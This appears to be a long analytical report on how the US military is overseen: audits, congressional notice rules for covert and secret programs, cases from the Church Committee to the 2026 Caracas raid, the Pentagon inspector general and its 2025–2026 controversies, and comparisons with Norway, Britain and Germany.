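The successes suggest that audits work best when managers benefit quickly. A maintenance officer can install a part that turns up in a warehouse, but replacing an accounting system can disrupt managers' work for years, and they may leave before the new system works. In 2026, GAO's *DOD Financial Management* found gaps in the Navy's plan for moving off its old systems, and the Navy fully accepted only one of five recommendations. Audits are therefore good at exposing such problems but too weak to make a reluctant service fix them.

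One Senate proposal would reward the department for passing an audit instead of penalizing it for failing. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for auditable financial statements*, in the year after a clean audit opinion the secretary could transfer up to $10 billion or 1 percent of the department's budget, whichever was greater, compared with $6 billion in fiscal 2026. This would give the whole leadership a reason to care about the accounts. But a clean opinion shows only that the department can record its spending, and Congress limits transfers because it also wants a say in how the money is used.

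## Oversight of secret military and intelligence programs

Voters cannot check the figures that the Pentagon alters to protect secrets, and they know even less about its secret weapons, raids and intelligence work. The few legislators and staff who check these on their behalf depend on the executive to tell them what exists, because a committee cannot question officials about a program it has never heard of. Much of the law on secret programs therefore concerns whom the executive must tell and when.

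### The Church Committee

After Congress created the CIA in 1947, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw it, mostly through private conversations. One of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that he and his colleagues were reluctant to ask about things he would rather not know.

This arrangement broke down after *The New York Times* reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The next month, the Senate voted 82–4 to set up a special committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. Its staff of about 150 used the agencies' files as well as testimony. The committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters over two decades, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams, and that the Army had kept files on about 100,000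 civilians. It also documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro.

Church's inquiry had advantages that would be hard to repeat, since Watergate had weakened the presidency and senators of both parties wanted answers. But it led to permanent institutions. The Senate created a standing intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress required warrants from a special court for most intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) also traces the rules on telling Congress about intelligence activities to the revelations of the 1970s.

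### Who has to be told

The rules depend on the activity's legal category. A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorize a covert action that has already happened.

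A special access program is a classified program open only to people who have the right clearance and whom officials have admitted individually. The Pentagon uses such programs mainly to protect advanced weapons and technology. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes acknowledged programs, whose existence is public, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is secret. The most sensitive are "waived" programs, for which the secretary of defense has waived the normal reports to Congress.

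| Activity | Legal basis | Who is told | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Title 50, section 3093 | Both intelligence committees | Normally before it starts | Demand documents, object in private, refuse future money |
| Covert action with limited notice | Same section | The Gang of Eight: party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee | Normally before it starts | The same, but by custom without notes or staff advice |
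| Special access program | Title 10, section 119 | The defense committees | At least 30 days before it starts | Review its cost and refuse to fund it |
| Waived program | Section 119(e) | The chair and senior minority member of each defense committee | When the secretary leaves information out of a report | Review it, but not share it with other members without Pentagon approval |
| Sensitive military operation | Title 10, section 130f | The defense committees | Within 48 hours after it | Hold closed hearings, change the law or the budget |

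Nobody in the table's third column has a veto. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the general law on intelligence oversight, activities can start without a committee's approval. A president can also delay notice of a covert action if he later explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define.

The Department of Defense's instruction on special access programs, *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), gives the oversight committees' staff directors and one security manager from each committee access to waived special access programs. The usual description, that only eight legislators know about these programs, is therefore slightly out of date. Access for staff directors matters because they can read budget documents that a committee chair has no time for. The intelligence committees' leaders also get access if a waived program concerns intelligence. For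 ordinary special access programs, the department may clear one staff member from each party on a committee to see everything in the committee's field. It never clears members' personal staff.

Some safeguards have changed without much attention. The requirement for annual reports on special access programs ended in December 2021, according to a note in the U.S. Code, but 30-day notice of new programs is still required. That same month, Congress barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defense committees' access to classified programs (U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*).

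Raising an alarm is much harder for someone inside a program. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires employees to tell the department's special access office when they brief a member of Congress. Contractors may not give Congress any program material without that office's approval. Whistleblower laws offer other routes for reporting problems.

Military operations come under weaker rules than covert actions, because the definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. The defense committees receive notice of sensitive military operations only afterward, within 48 hours. Sensitive operations include raids to kill or capture particular people, some operations in self-defense and, since 2021, hostage rescues. The U.S. Code required only "prompt" notice until Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016. The same deadline applies to sensitive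 military cyber operations.

An administration can change who hears about a mission by changing who is in charge of it. Navy commandos killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 under the CIA's authority, so the rules on covert action applied. If they had flown the same mission under military authority, the law on sensitive operations would have allowed the Pentagon to tell the congressional committees two days later.

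### Rockefeller's letter

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to eavesdrop without warrants on the international calls and emails of people in the United States. His administration briefed only a few congressional leaders, including Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. On July 17, 2003, the day of a briefing, Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. According to Media Matters (2006), he wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

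In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, James Risen, one of the two reporters who later exposed the program, wrote that there was no evidence Cheney ever replied to Rockefeller's letter. The surveillance continued. Rockefeller released the letter after *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, when the White House was citing its briefings of Congress as evidence of oversight. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported that other Democrats who had attended the briefings also denied approving the program.

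Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, told reporters that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005), he also said that senators had real power over the executive and that "feigning helplessness" was not part of it.

Roberts was right about a senator's formal powers, but most of them require other senators' support. To cut off the money, Rockefeller would have needed votes from colleagues who were not allowed to know what they were voting on. The Senate has a procedure for publishing secrets over a president's objection, but it starts with a vote by the intelligence committee, most of whose members knew nothing about the program. He could have described the program on the Senate floor, since the Constitution protects members from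 prosecution for what they say there. But he would have exposed an operation he did not fully understand, and the Senate could have expelled him.

He might have pushed harder for a lawyer. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their counsel or talk to committee colleagues. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that congressional researchers found these limits seem to be a convention rather than a binding rule. The limits may not even have applied to the surveillance. The Federation noted that Dennis Blair, the nominee for director of national intelligence in 2009, told senators it was not a covert action, so notice to Congress should not have been limited.

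Congress revised the rules in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The White House threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder version, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice and, every 180 days, either open the finding to the full committees or explain why not. The other committee members must at least be told that a finding exists and given a general description of it. If the administration had treated the program as a covert action, Rockefeller's colleagues would have known under these rules that there was something to ask about.

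### What the Senate learned from CIA documents

The CIA briefed equally few members of Congress on its interrogation program. From 2002 it told the leaders of the intelligence committees about its methods, which included waterboarding, but the full Senate intelligence committee heard about them only in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced the program to the public. In late 2007 the committee learned from a newspaper that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency offered written records instead, and two committee staff members spent months reading them. They found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had described.

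In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14–1 for a full investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Its staff worked in a CIA-leased building in Virginia, where the agency gave them more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. The resulting study, of about 6,700 pages, concluded that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly. It also found that the agency had repeatedly given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about how harsh its interrogation methods were and how well they worked. Because the CIA's briefings to Congress were themselves inaccurate, the staff could find the errors only by comparing what officials had told Congress with what interrogators had written at the time.

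The CIA's control over access to the documents also gave it some control over the inquiry. In 2010 agency personnel removed more than 900 documents from the staff's computers without telling the staff. Later, CIA employees searched those computers to find out how the staff had obtained an internal agency review. The CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that five employees had acted improperly, and the agency's director apologized to the committee's leaders. An agency review board recommended no punishment.

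The study has weaknesses. The committee did not interview CIA officers for it, partly because of a criminal investigation, and most of the committee's Republicans withdrew from the work. The CIA admitted some failings but insisted that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. For oversight, whether the interrogations worked matters less than the mismatch between the CIA's records and its briefings, which the agency partly conceded.

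The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation program came too late to stop the program, which President Obama ended in January 2009. Its main effect was on future policy. In June 2015, six months after the committee published a summary of its study, the Senate voted 78–21 to limit all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. The limit became law in that year's National Defense Authorization Act. No CIA officer was prosecuted as a result of the study.

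### Niger and the limits of notice

In June 2017, the White House told Congress in a public letter that about 645 US troops were in Niger. That October, militants linked to the Islamic State killed four American soldiers in an ambush on their joint patrol near the village of Tongo Tongo. Senator Lindsey Graham, a member of the Armed Services Committee, responded, "We don't know exactly where we're at in the world, militarily." Better notice would not have prevented this confusion in Congress, because the White House had already disclosed the deployment.

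Guenov and Ross, who had worked for both Congress and the Pentagon, blame a shortage of staff. In 2018 the two armed services committees had only about 100 employees between them. One person on the Senate committee's majority staff handled oversight of military operations in the Middle East and Latin America, as well as drug enforcement and foreign policy in several regions. Professional staff there stayed about three and a half years on average.

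With more staff, Congress might have noticed the deployment, but probably not the mission that ended in the ambush. A Pentagon investigation found that officers had told their superiors the patrol was a visit to local leaders, when its aim was to find a militant commander. Headquarters therefore had no accurate account to give Congress.

Guenov and Ross also note that several committees share responsibility for intelligence and military operations, so each may see only part of a mission. After the bin Laden raid, the Senate Intelligence Committee and an armed services subcommittee held a joint closed hearing, where members could discuss the whole operation together for the first time. Guenov and Ross knew of no similar hearing in the years that followed.

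### Norway and Britain

Norway's parliament elects a seven-member body, the EOS Committee, to carry out routine oversight of the military intelligence service, the domestic security service and other security bodies. Members of parliament cannot serve on it. The committee has its own expert staff, inspects the services regularly, searches their computer systems and investigates complaints from the public. It does not have to wait for a minister to notify it, but a special procedure limits its access to the military intelligence service's most sensitive information, such as the identities of sources.

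The EOS committee has caught at least one serious violation. In 2019 it reported that the domestic security service had unlawfully collected information on airline passengers for years. In 2016 it warned parliament that the law on military intelligence no longer fitted modern surveillance, which helped lead to a new law in 2020. But the committee mainly checks whether the services obeyed the law, usually after the fact, and it cannot order them to stop. It also does not judge whether an operation is wise, so a country with a large covert action program would still need legislators to do that.

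Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of parliament. The prime minister nominates them, can remove sensitive material from their reports, and controls when the reports reach parliament. Ministers can also withhold some kinds of information from the committee. In an inquiry into Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after September 11, the committee read about 40,000 documents and found 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions to allies after learning of or suspecting mistreatment. But the government would not let the committee question the officers who had been in the field, so the committee ended the inquiry in 2018 without final conclusions.

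Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has resisted political pressure better than its rules would suggest. In October 2019 it sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics, and he did not release it before that December's election. In July 2020 Johnson's allies tried to install a loyal chairman, but Julian Lewis, a Conservative, won the position with opposition votes, and the committee published the report within a week. It still cannot examine Britain's special forces, whose operations governments refuse to discuss with any parliamentary committee.

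The EOS committee has better access and is more independent of the government of the day than the British committee, but the British committee's members can speak in parliament and press ministers on policy. Neither committee has Congress's power over funding.

### Notice in 2025 and 2026

The Gang of Eight rule covers covert actions, but presidents often call the same eight leaders before openly acknowledged attacks. No statute requires these calls. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into combat and to report within 48 hours afterward, but it does not specify whom they should consult. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration mostly sent the written reports on time but varied widely in whom it called beforehand.

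Republican congressional leaders knew in advance about the US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, got a short call with few details. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, learned of the attack only afterward. That October, the administration briefed a group of Republican senators on its strikes against suspected drug boats and left out the Democrats. Briefing only the president's party defeats much of the purpose of notice, because that party is less likely to object.

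On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that the administration had not told Congress beforehand, and Trump explained that Congress tends to leak. A raid to seize a particular person fits the definition of a sensitive military operation, so the law on such operations required notice only within 48 hours afterward. Senator Andy Kim also accused Rubio and Hegseth of telling senators in briefings a few weeks before the raid that the administration was not seeking regime change.

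Before the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, Rubio called the Gang of Eight and, according to the White House, reached seven of them. This notice was wider than in June 2025 and included Democrats. But a phone call hours before a war gives eight people no practical way to influence it, especially if they cannot discuss it with anyone.

### Does Congress leak?

Presidents have some good reasons to tell few people. A leak before a raid can get the troops carrying it out killed, and a foreign government may refuse to help if it thinks its role will become public. In 1980 the Carter administration told Congress about the CIA's rescue of six American diplomats from Tehran only after they were safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reports that supporters of limited notice also argue that the leaders who are briefed can take their concerns to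 the president and use Congress's control over spending if he ignores them.

Congress has leaked secrets. In 1976 a House committee's report on the CIA reached *The Village Voice* after the House had voted to keep it secret. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the same committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

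But withholding information from Congress has often failed to keep it secret. President Reagan hid his arms sales to Iran from the intelligence committees for about ten months in 1986, until a Lebanese magazine revealed them. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was a source for the story on warrantless surveillance. Semafor reported that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, unlike Congress, learned of the Caracas raid before it began, and that they held the story to protect the troops. In 2025 Hegseth revealed strike details to a journalist in Signal messages, and Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela.

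The bin Laden operation supports the same conclusion. In December 2010, five months before the raid, the CIA asked Congress for permission to move tens of millions of dollars to pay for watching the house in Pakistan, and the few members who knew kept it secret.

These cases are a small and uneven sample, since the public rarely learns who leaked something, and they can't show what would have happened if more legislators had known about the Caracas raid. Still, they give little reason to think that Congress is the main source of leaks, and usually far more people in the executive branch know a secret. The risk of leaks is a persuasive reason to limit what legislators are told in the hours or days before a raid. It is a much weaker reason for surveillance or detention programs that last for years, because a committee has time to read the documents and a mistake can continue as long as nobody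 outside the program looks at it.

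## Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department, while Congress has to ask the department what its secret programs are doing. The inspector general audits programs, investigates senior officials and contractors, and takes complaints from service members, civilian staff and outsiders. The office sees far more of the department's records than a congressional committee does, but it cannot punish anyone, and the president can fire the inspector general.

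### Two kinds of inspector general

Most inspectors general in the US armed forces work for a commander. Army inspectors general serve on the commander's personal staff. They train and inspect units, help soldiers with problems, and investigate when the commander tells them to. The Army describes them as the commander's "eyes, ears, voice, and conscience", according to STL.News (2026). They can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. This arrangement helps a general find out why a battalion's trucks keep breaking down, but it is less useful to a soldier with a complaint about the general. That soldier can go to an inspector general at a higher headquarters.

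The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent because the position is based on a law, the Inspector General Act. Congress passed the act in 1978, after Watergate, and extended it to the Defense Department in 1982. The office usually goes by DoD OIG, but since April 2026 it has also used "Department of War" titles under its *Guidance for use of Department of War Secondary Titles* (2026).

The act and its later amendments set these rules:

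- The president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, which is supposed to rest on integrity and professional skill, not party. A member of the armed forces cannot hold the Pentagon post.
- The office has a right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders. It can also subpoena witnesses, but not federal employees.
- Every six months the inspector general reports to the secretary, who has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may not edit it.
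- The president can remove the inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

In most departments, the head cannot stop an inspector general's inquiry. The secretary of defense can, if the inquiry needs access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other information whose disclosure would threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must give them reasons within another 30. The office does examine secret programs. Three of the reports it issued between April and September 2025 have public titles that identify their subject only as "a Classified Program".

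### From the hotline to discipline

Complaints usually reach the Pentagon's inspector general through a hotline, which received 12,470 in fiscal 2018, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019). Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) reported that the hotline received more than 8,000 allegations in the six months to March 2022, most commonly about personal misconduct or ethics. The office keeps some cases, especially those about senior officials, and sends many others to the armed services' own inspectors general.

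Suppose an Army captain tells an inspector general that her commander has falsified maintenance records. Two months later, the commander gives her a poor evaluation, which could keep her from being promoted. She files a second complaint, alleging reprisal. Investigators first check whether she made a "protected communication", such as a report of lawbreaking to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and whether she then received an unfavorable personnel action. They also ask whether the commander knew about her report, and whether he would have given her the same evaluation without it. The last question is usually the hardest, because a commander can nearly always find something to criticize.

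The Army's inspector general may investigate, but the Pentagon's inspector general has to approve the result. The law allows 180 days, after which the investigators must explain the delay. If they uphold the captain's complaint, her commander's superiors decide whether to punish him. To remove the evaluation from her file, she has to apply to a separate Army board that corrects military records. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2012) found that neither the inspector general nor the boards consistently tracked whether whistleblowers got relief, and that the data on punishment were unreliable.

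In 2018, the hotline received complaints about Ronny Jackson, a Navy rear admiral who had been the White House physician. The investigation took almost three years, partly because of a dispute over whether White House lawyers could attend interviews. In March 2021, the office reported that Jackson had mistreated subordinates and misused alcohol on two presidential trips, which he denied. By then he had retired from the Navy and won a seat in Congress. The Navy lowered his retired rank to captain in 2022, and a new Navy secretary restored it in 2025; the inspector general had no say in either decision.

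Consequences are more certain when the misconduct is a crime. The office has its own criminal investigators, who can take evidence to federal prosecutors. In May 2025, a jury convicted Robert Burke, a retired admiral, of bribery for steering a contract to a company in exchange for a future job there. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison that September.

### The record

The two latest six-month reports are DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) and DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). They give these totals:

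| | April–September 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and evaluation reports and advisories | 93 | 71 |
| Recommendations | 353 | 234 |
| Potential financial benefits identified | $3.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Money recovered through criminal investigations | $1.22 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Administrative investigations completed | 16 | 15 |

The office calculates that it returned $9.88 to the government for every dollar it spent in the second period. Recovered money is the more solid measure, though it varies widely because one large fraud case can dominate a period. Potential benefits depend on the department accepting the auditors' advice. In the first period, more than half of them came from a single audit of funds for replacing weapons the United States had sent to Ukraine. The auditors found that the department lacked proper documents for $5.7 billion in cost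 estimates and had not returned $519.6 million it no longer needed.

Hotline complaints account for little of the money recovered. Investigations that began with them recovered $13.9 million in the six months to March 2022. The hotline is mainly useful for exposing misconduct that an auditor would not find in the accounts.

The 31 administrative investigations cover misconduct by senior officials, reprisal, and attempts to stop service members from contacting an inspector general or Congress. They are few compared with the thousands of complaints, although the services' inspectors general handle many more. Most reprisal complaints end without a full investigation, and investigators uphold only a minority of those they pursue. One complaint that succeeded in 2025 came from a security guard at a Honeywell site in Minneapolis who had reported neglected duties, falsified time records and drug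 activity. The office found that Honeywell had retaliated by telling a subcontractor to remove the guard from the contract.

A low rate of upheld complaints could mean that many complaints are weak, or that reprisal is too hard to prove. In its 2019 review, GAO checked all 125 cases involving Senate-confirmed civilian appointees that the office had dismissed without investigation over five years. It found the paperwork generally in order, which suggests that the office followed its procedure but does not establish that every dismissal was right.

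GAO found more serious problems with speed. In 2012 it reported that the office generally missed the 180-day requirement in military reprisal cases and had not recorded key dates accurately enough to measure the delays. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) examined civilian and contractor reprisal investigations closed in fiscal 2013 to 2015 and found that more than 83 percent had missed their deadlines. In fiscal 2015, contractor cases averaged 285 days against a limit of 180, and the slowest group of civilian cases averaged 608 days against a goal of 240.

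In fiscal 2018, about 85 percent of the office's investigations of reprisal and of senior officials still ran late. The figures cover different kinds of cases, so they do not prove that the office got slower. But by November 2018 the department had carried out 18 of GAO's 25 earlier recommendations without solving the problem. A delay of a year or two can do lasting damage to a whistleblower waiting for a promotion or to an innocent officer under investigation.

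Audit findings can take even longer to have an effect. In 2025 the office reported that the department had failed for the 14th year in a row to produce reliable estimates of its improper payments, partly because it could not list all the payments some programs had made. The inspector general had first told it to fix that problem in fiscal 2016.

### The firings of January 2025

The act's protection against removal has a large gap, because a president can leave the post empty. The Pentagon had no confirmed inspector general from January 2016 to December 2022, when Robert Storch took office. Acting officials ran the office in the meantime, and a president can replace them much more easily. Donald Trump replaced the acting head, Glenn Fine, in April 2020, shortly after other inspectors general had chosen Fine to lead oversight of pandemic spending.

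On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including Storch. Each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their departments then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that Trump has fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet department inspectors general.

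During his first term, Trump justified firing inspectors general only by saying he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for such firings. When Trump fired inspectors general in January 2025, he gave Congress neither reasons nor notice.

Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the act, but she refused to reinstate them. They had to show irreparable harm, and she did not think losing 30 days of work qualified. If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given the required notice and lawfully removed them a month later. According to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law when ousting 8 inspectors general*, she put off a final decision on their claims, including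 back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The inspectors general's case was still open in July 2026.

The administration argues that the act unconstitutionally restricts the president's control of the executive branch. The argument for letting presidents choose officials who exercise executive power is serious, since voters hold the president responsible for them. But the notice rule leaves that choice with the president and only requires him to explain it. In practice, it gives Congress a month to object, and Reyes's ruling suggests that a president who doesn't give notice may at worst owe some back pay.

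### Investigating the secretary

Two months after Storch's firing, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked his former office to investigate Pete Hegseth's Signal messages. The acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, had no Senate confirmation and had to investigate the head of his own department, but his office still published unwelcome findings.

Hegseth did not agree to an interview, in which investigators could have challenged his account, though it would not have recovered the deleted messages. In his written statement, he described what he had sent as "non-specific general details" that he could safely treat as unclassified. According to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025), he had sent the number of piloted aircraft and the times of their strikes, roughly two to four hours in advance. The act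 does not let the office subpoena testimony from a federal employee, so investigators could not make him explain the difference.

The inspectors resisted pressure to soften the report. A Pentagon lawyer asked them to add "context" to the findings but supplied no documents to support it. They left the added context out and printed the lawyer's comments separately. They also found that Hegseth and his office had failed to keep the messages as official records, which federal law requires.

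Salon's *Created a risk* reported that Hegseth's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the result "a TOTAL exoneration", while Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called it "a damning review". Parnell was wrong, because the investigators found that Hegseth had broken department rules and put the mission and pilots at risk. According to TRT World, Parnell also claimed the report showed that "no classified information was shared", but the investigators had confirmed only that Hegseth had the authority to decide what counted as classified.

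### The inspector general who declined

By February 2026 the office again had a confirmed head, Trump nominee Platte Moring. His first public test came from a much less serious incident in late March, when an Army helicopter crew flew near the home of Kid Rock, a musician who supports Trump, and over a "No Kings" protest against the president. The Army suspended the pilots, but Hegseth reversed the suspension.

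Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, an advocacy group, asked Moring to find out whether the flights had broken ethics rules and what they had cost. The office replied in a letter dated April 24 that Hegseth had the authority to end any administrative review and had decided not to pursue the matter. According to the letter, which Bloomberg quoted, the inspector general "will not investigate" that decision. The group's president, Donald Sherman, called the response "antithetical to the role of an inspector general".

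Inspectors general turn down many requests, and an office with about 30 administrative investigations a year could reasonably decide that a helicopter flight was not worth one. The reason Moring's office gave is more worrying. If the inspector general treats a matter as finished whenever the secretary closes it, the secretary can end an inquiry without using his legal power to stop one, and without having to tell Congress. Hegseth could probably end the Army's own review, since the Army answers to him. But the act lets him stop the inspector general only on certain secret matters, which do not obviously include a flight over a musician's house, and it requires that Congress be told when he does.

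### Faster complaints and fewer anonymous ones

On September 30, 2025, while the Signal investigation was still under way, Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers that the inspector general's complaint process "has been weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". The same week, he signed a memo ordering the inspector general to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous, dismiss complaints that were not credible, and set tighter deadlines for filing and investigating complaints.

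Critics expected fewer people to come forward. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, said that many service members fear their own chain of command, according to The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog, advocates say it will silence complaints*. The memo also included a reminder to service members that military law punishes false statements, which could frighten someone with an honest suspicion but little proof. Don Christensen, a former Air Force chief prosecutor, said he knew of no data showing that investigations took too long or that serial complainers were a serious problem.

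GAO's reviews, which Christensen overlooked, support Hegseth's demand for faster investigations. An officer under investigation can lose a promotion or a command while waiting, even if investigators eventually clear him. Christensen had the better case about serial complainers, because Hegseth offered no evidence.

The dispute over anonymity depends partly on whether complainants can trust investigators with their names. The Inspector General Act forbids inspectors general from revealing an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable. But GAO found in 2019 that between 2016 and 2018, staff in every inspector general office it examined could open sensitive whistleblower records they had no need to see. The Air Force's system let users from other parts of the department see complainants' identities.

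Investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous complainant follow-up questions, and an accused officer cannot easily show that the complainant had a grudge. These are reasons to require independent evidence before acting on an anonymous complaint, but not to reject it outright. In May 2024, the office received three anonymous complaints within five days about Antonio Aguto, the general who led the US group organizing military aid to Ukraine. It opened an investigation on June 6 (DoD OIG, 2026). If the office had required a name first, it might have had to wait for someone willing to accuse a general openly.

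The Army issued its version of the reforms in Directive 2026-05, dated March 19, 2026. Its inspectors general now have seven duty days to decide whether a misconduct complaint is credible. They can close it if it lacks credible evidence, repeats an earlier complaint without new facts, or concerns something more than a year old, unless compelling new evidence emerges. A commander who receives a credible complaint from them generally has 30 duty days to complete an investigation. A legal adviser must first train the investigating officer. The accused, known complainants and the inspector general receive updates every 14 duty days.

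These rules, particularly the updates and the training, could help both sides. But the Army considers information credible only if it is attributable to someone or corroborated. An anonymous complaint therefore needs supporting evidence to qualify, and inspectors general have only seven duty days to look for it. A soldier who suspects fraud may have no access to the records that would prove it.

Under the directive, an inspector general who refers a complaint to the command also has no authority over how the command handles it. The commander can repeat the credibility assessment and decide what to do, with exceptions for some complaints from the Pentagon hotline. STL.News notes that Army inspectors general never had the power to command, so this mostly confirms existing practice. It also leaves an old weakness in place, because a commander may have a conflict of interest over a complaint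 about a trusted deputy. Congress took decisions on sexual-assault prosecutions away from commanders over a similar concern, doubting that they could always judge such cases fairly. Some other democracies deal with this by letting service members complain to a body that answers to parliament. Australia instead gives the job to a military inspector general outside the chain of command, whose office led the inquiry into killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan.

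### Audits that continue

Moring's office still publishes critical work. In August 2026, it released a follow-up audit of whether the department kept staff from improperly viewing the health records of well-known people (DoW OIG, 2026). It also supervises the yearly financial audit that the department keeps failing and leads oversight of the military campaign against suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific.

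The most politically sensitive audit began on November 20, 2026. Democratic lawmakers had requested it after *The Washington Post* reported that companies with ties to Trump's sons had received $3.2 billion in Pentagon contracts, investments and loans. One of the companies, the magnet manufacturer Vulcan Elements, received a $620 million loan, and Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in a firm that invested in it. The auditors will examine whether the department followed the law in making such awards, particularly whether it prevented improper influence and protected confidential information. They plan to focus on large awards in fields such as rare earth minerals, drones and "super intelligence".

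The decision to start this audit counts against the view that Moring simply protects the administration. But the office has not named Vulcan as a target, and it acknowledges in a memo quoted by RedState that limited resources restrict the audit's scope. If the sample leaves out the awards that prompted the request, the report could be accurate without answering the lawmakers' question.

Staffing could become a wider constraint. The Partnership for Public Service found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than they had in 2020 to 2024. These averages cover the whole Cabinet, so they do not show how far the Pentagon's office has declined. That office's drop from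 93 reports to 71 is not good evidence of a decline, because the two counts cover different halves of the year. On average, Congress has so far refused to make the budget cuts the administration requested for these offices.

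## Military ombudsmen and parliamentary commissioners

A military ombudsman, unlike a US inspector general, works outside the chain of command and, in some countries, outside the defense ministry. The job is mainly to help individual service members, not commanders or the department. An ombudsman usually starts with one person's complaint of unfair treatment, investigates it, and recommends a remedy, but can seldom order one.

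### Germany's commissioner

West Germany created new armed forces in 1955. Politicians feared that the army might become a state within the state, as it had in the 1920s, or treat recruits as brutally as earlier German armies had. They wanted soldiers to be "citizens in uniform" who kept most of their rights. So in 1956 the Bundestag wrote a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces into the constitution, to protect soldiers' basic rights and help parliament oversee the military. The first commissioner took office in 1959.

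Ernst Paul, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, took the idea from Sweden, where he had lived in exile from the Nazis. Since 1915, Sweden's parliament had chosen a military ombudsman who handled complaints, inspected units and could prosecute officers for breaking the law. In 1968 Sweden merged the office with that of the civilian ombudsman. The merged office can still prosecute, but soldiers no longer have an ombudsman who deals only with them.

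Germany kept a separate office. Under the law reprinted in the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces' *Annual Report 2025 (67th Report)* (2026), the Bundestag elects the commissioner for five years by secret ballot, without debate. Electing or dismissing a commissioner takes a majority of all members, and the defense committee must request a dismissal. The office is funded from parliament's budget, and its staff work for parliament. The defense minister therefore cannot choose or dismiss the commissioner or cut the office's funds. The governing parties can still elect one of their own. Henning Otte, who became commissioner in June 2025 after 20 years on the defense committee, is a Christian Democrat, and his party led the coalition then in power.

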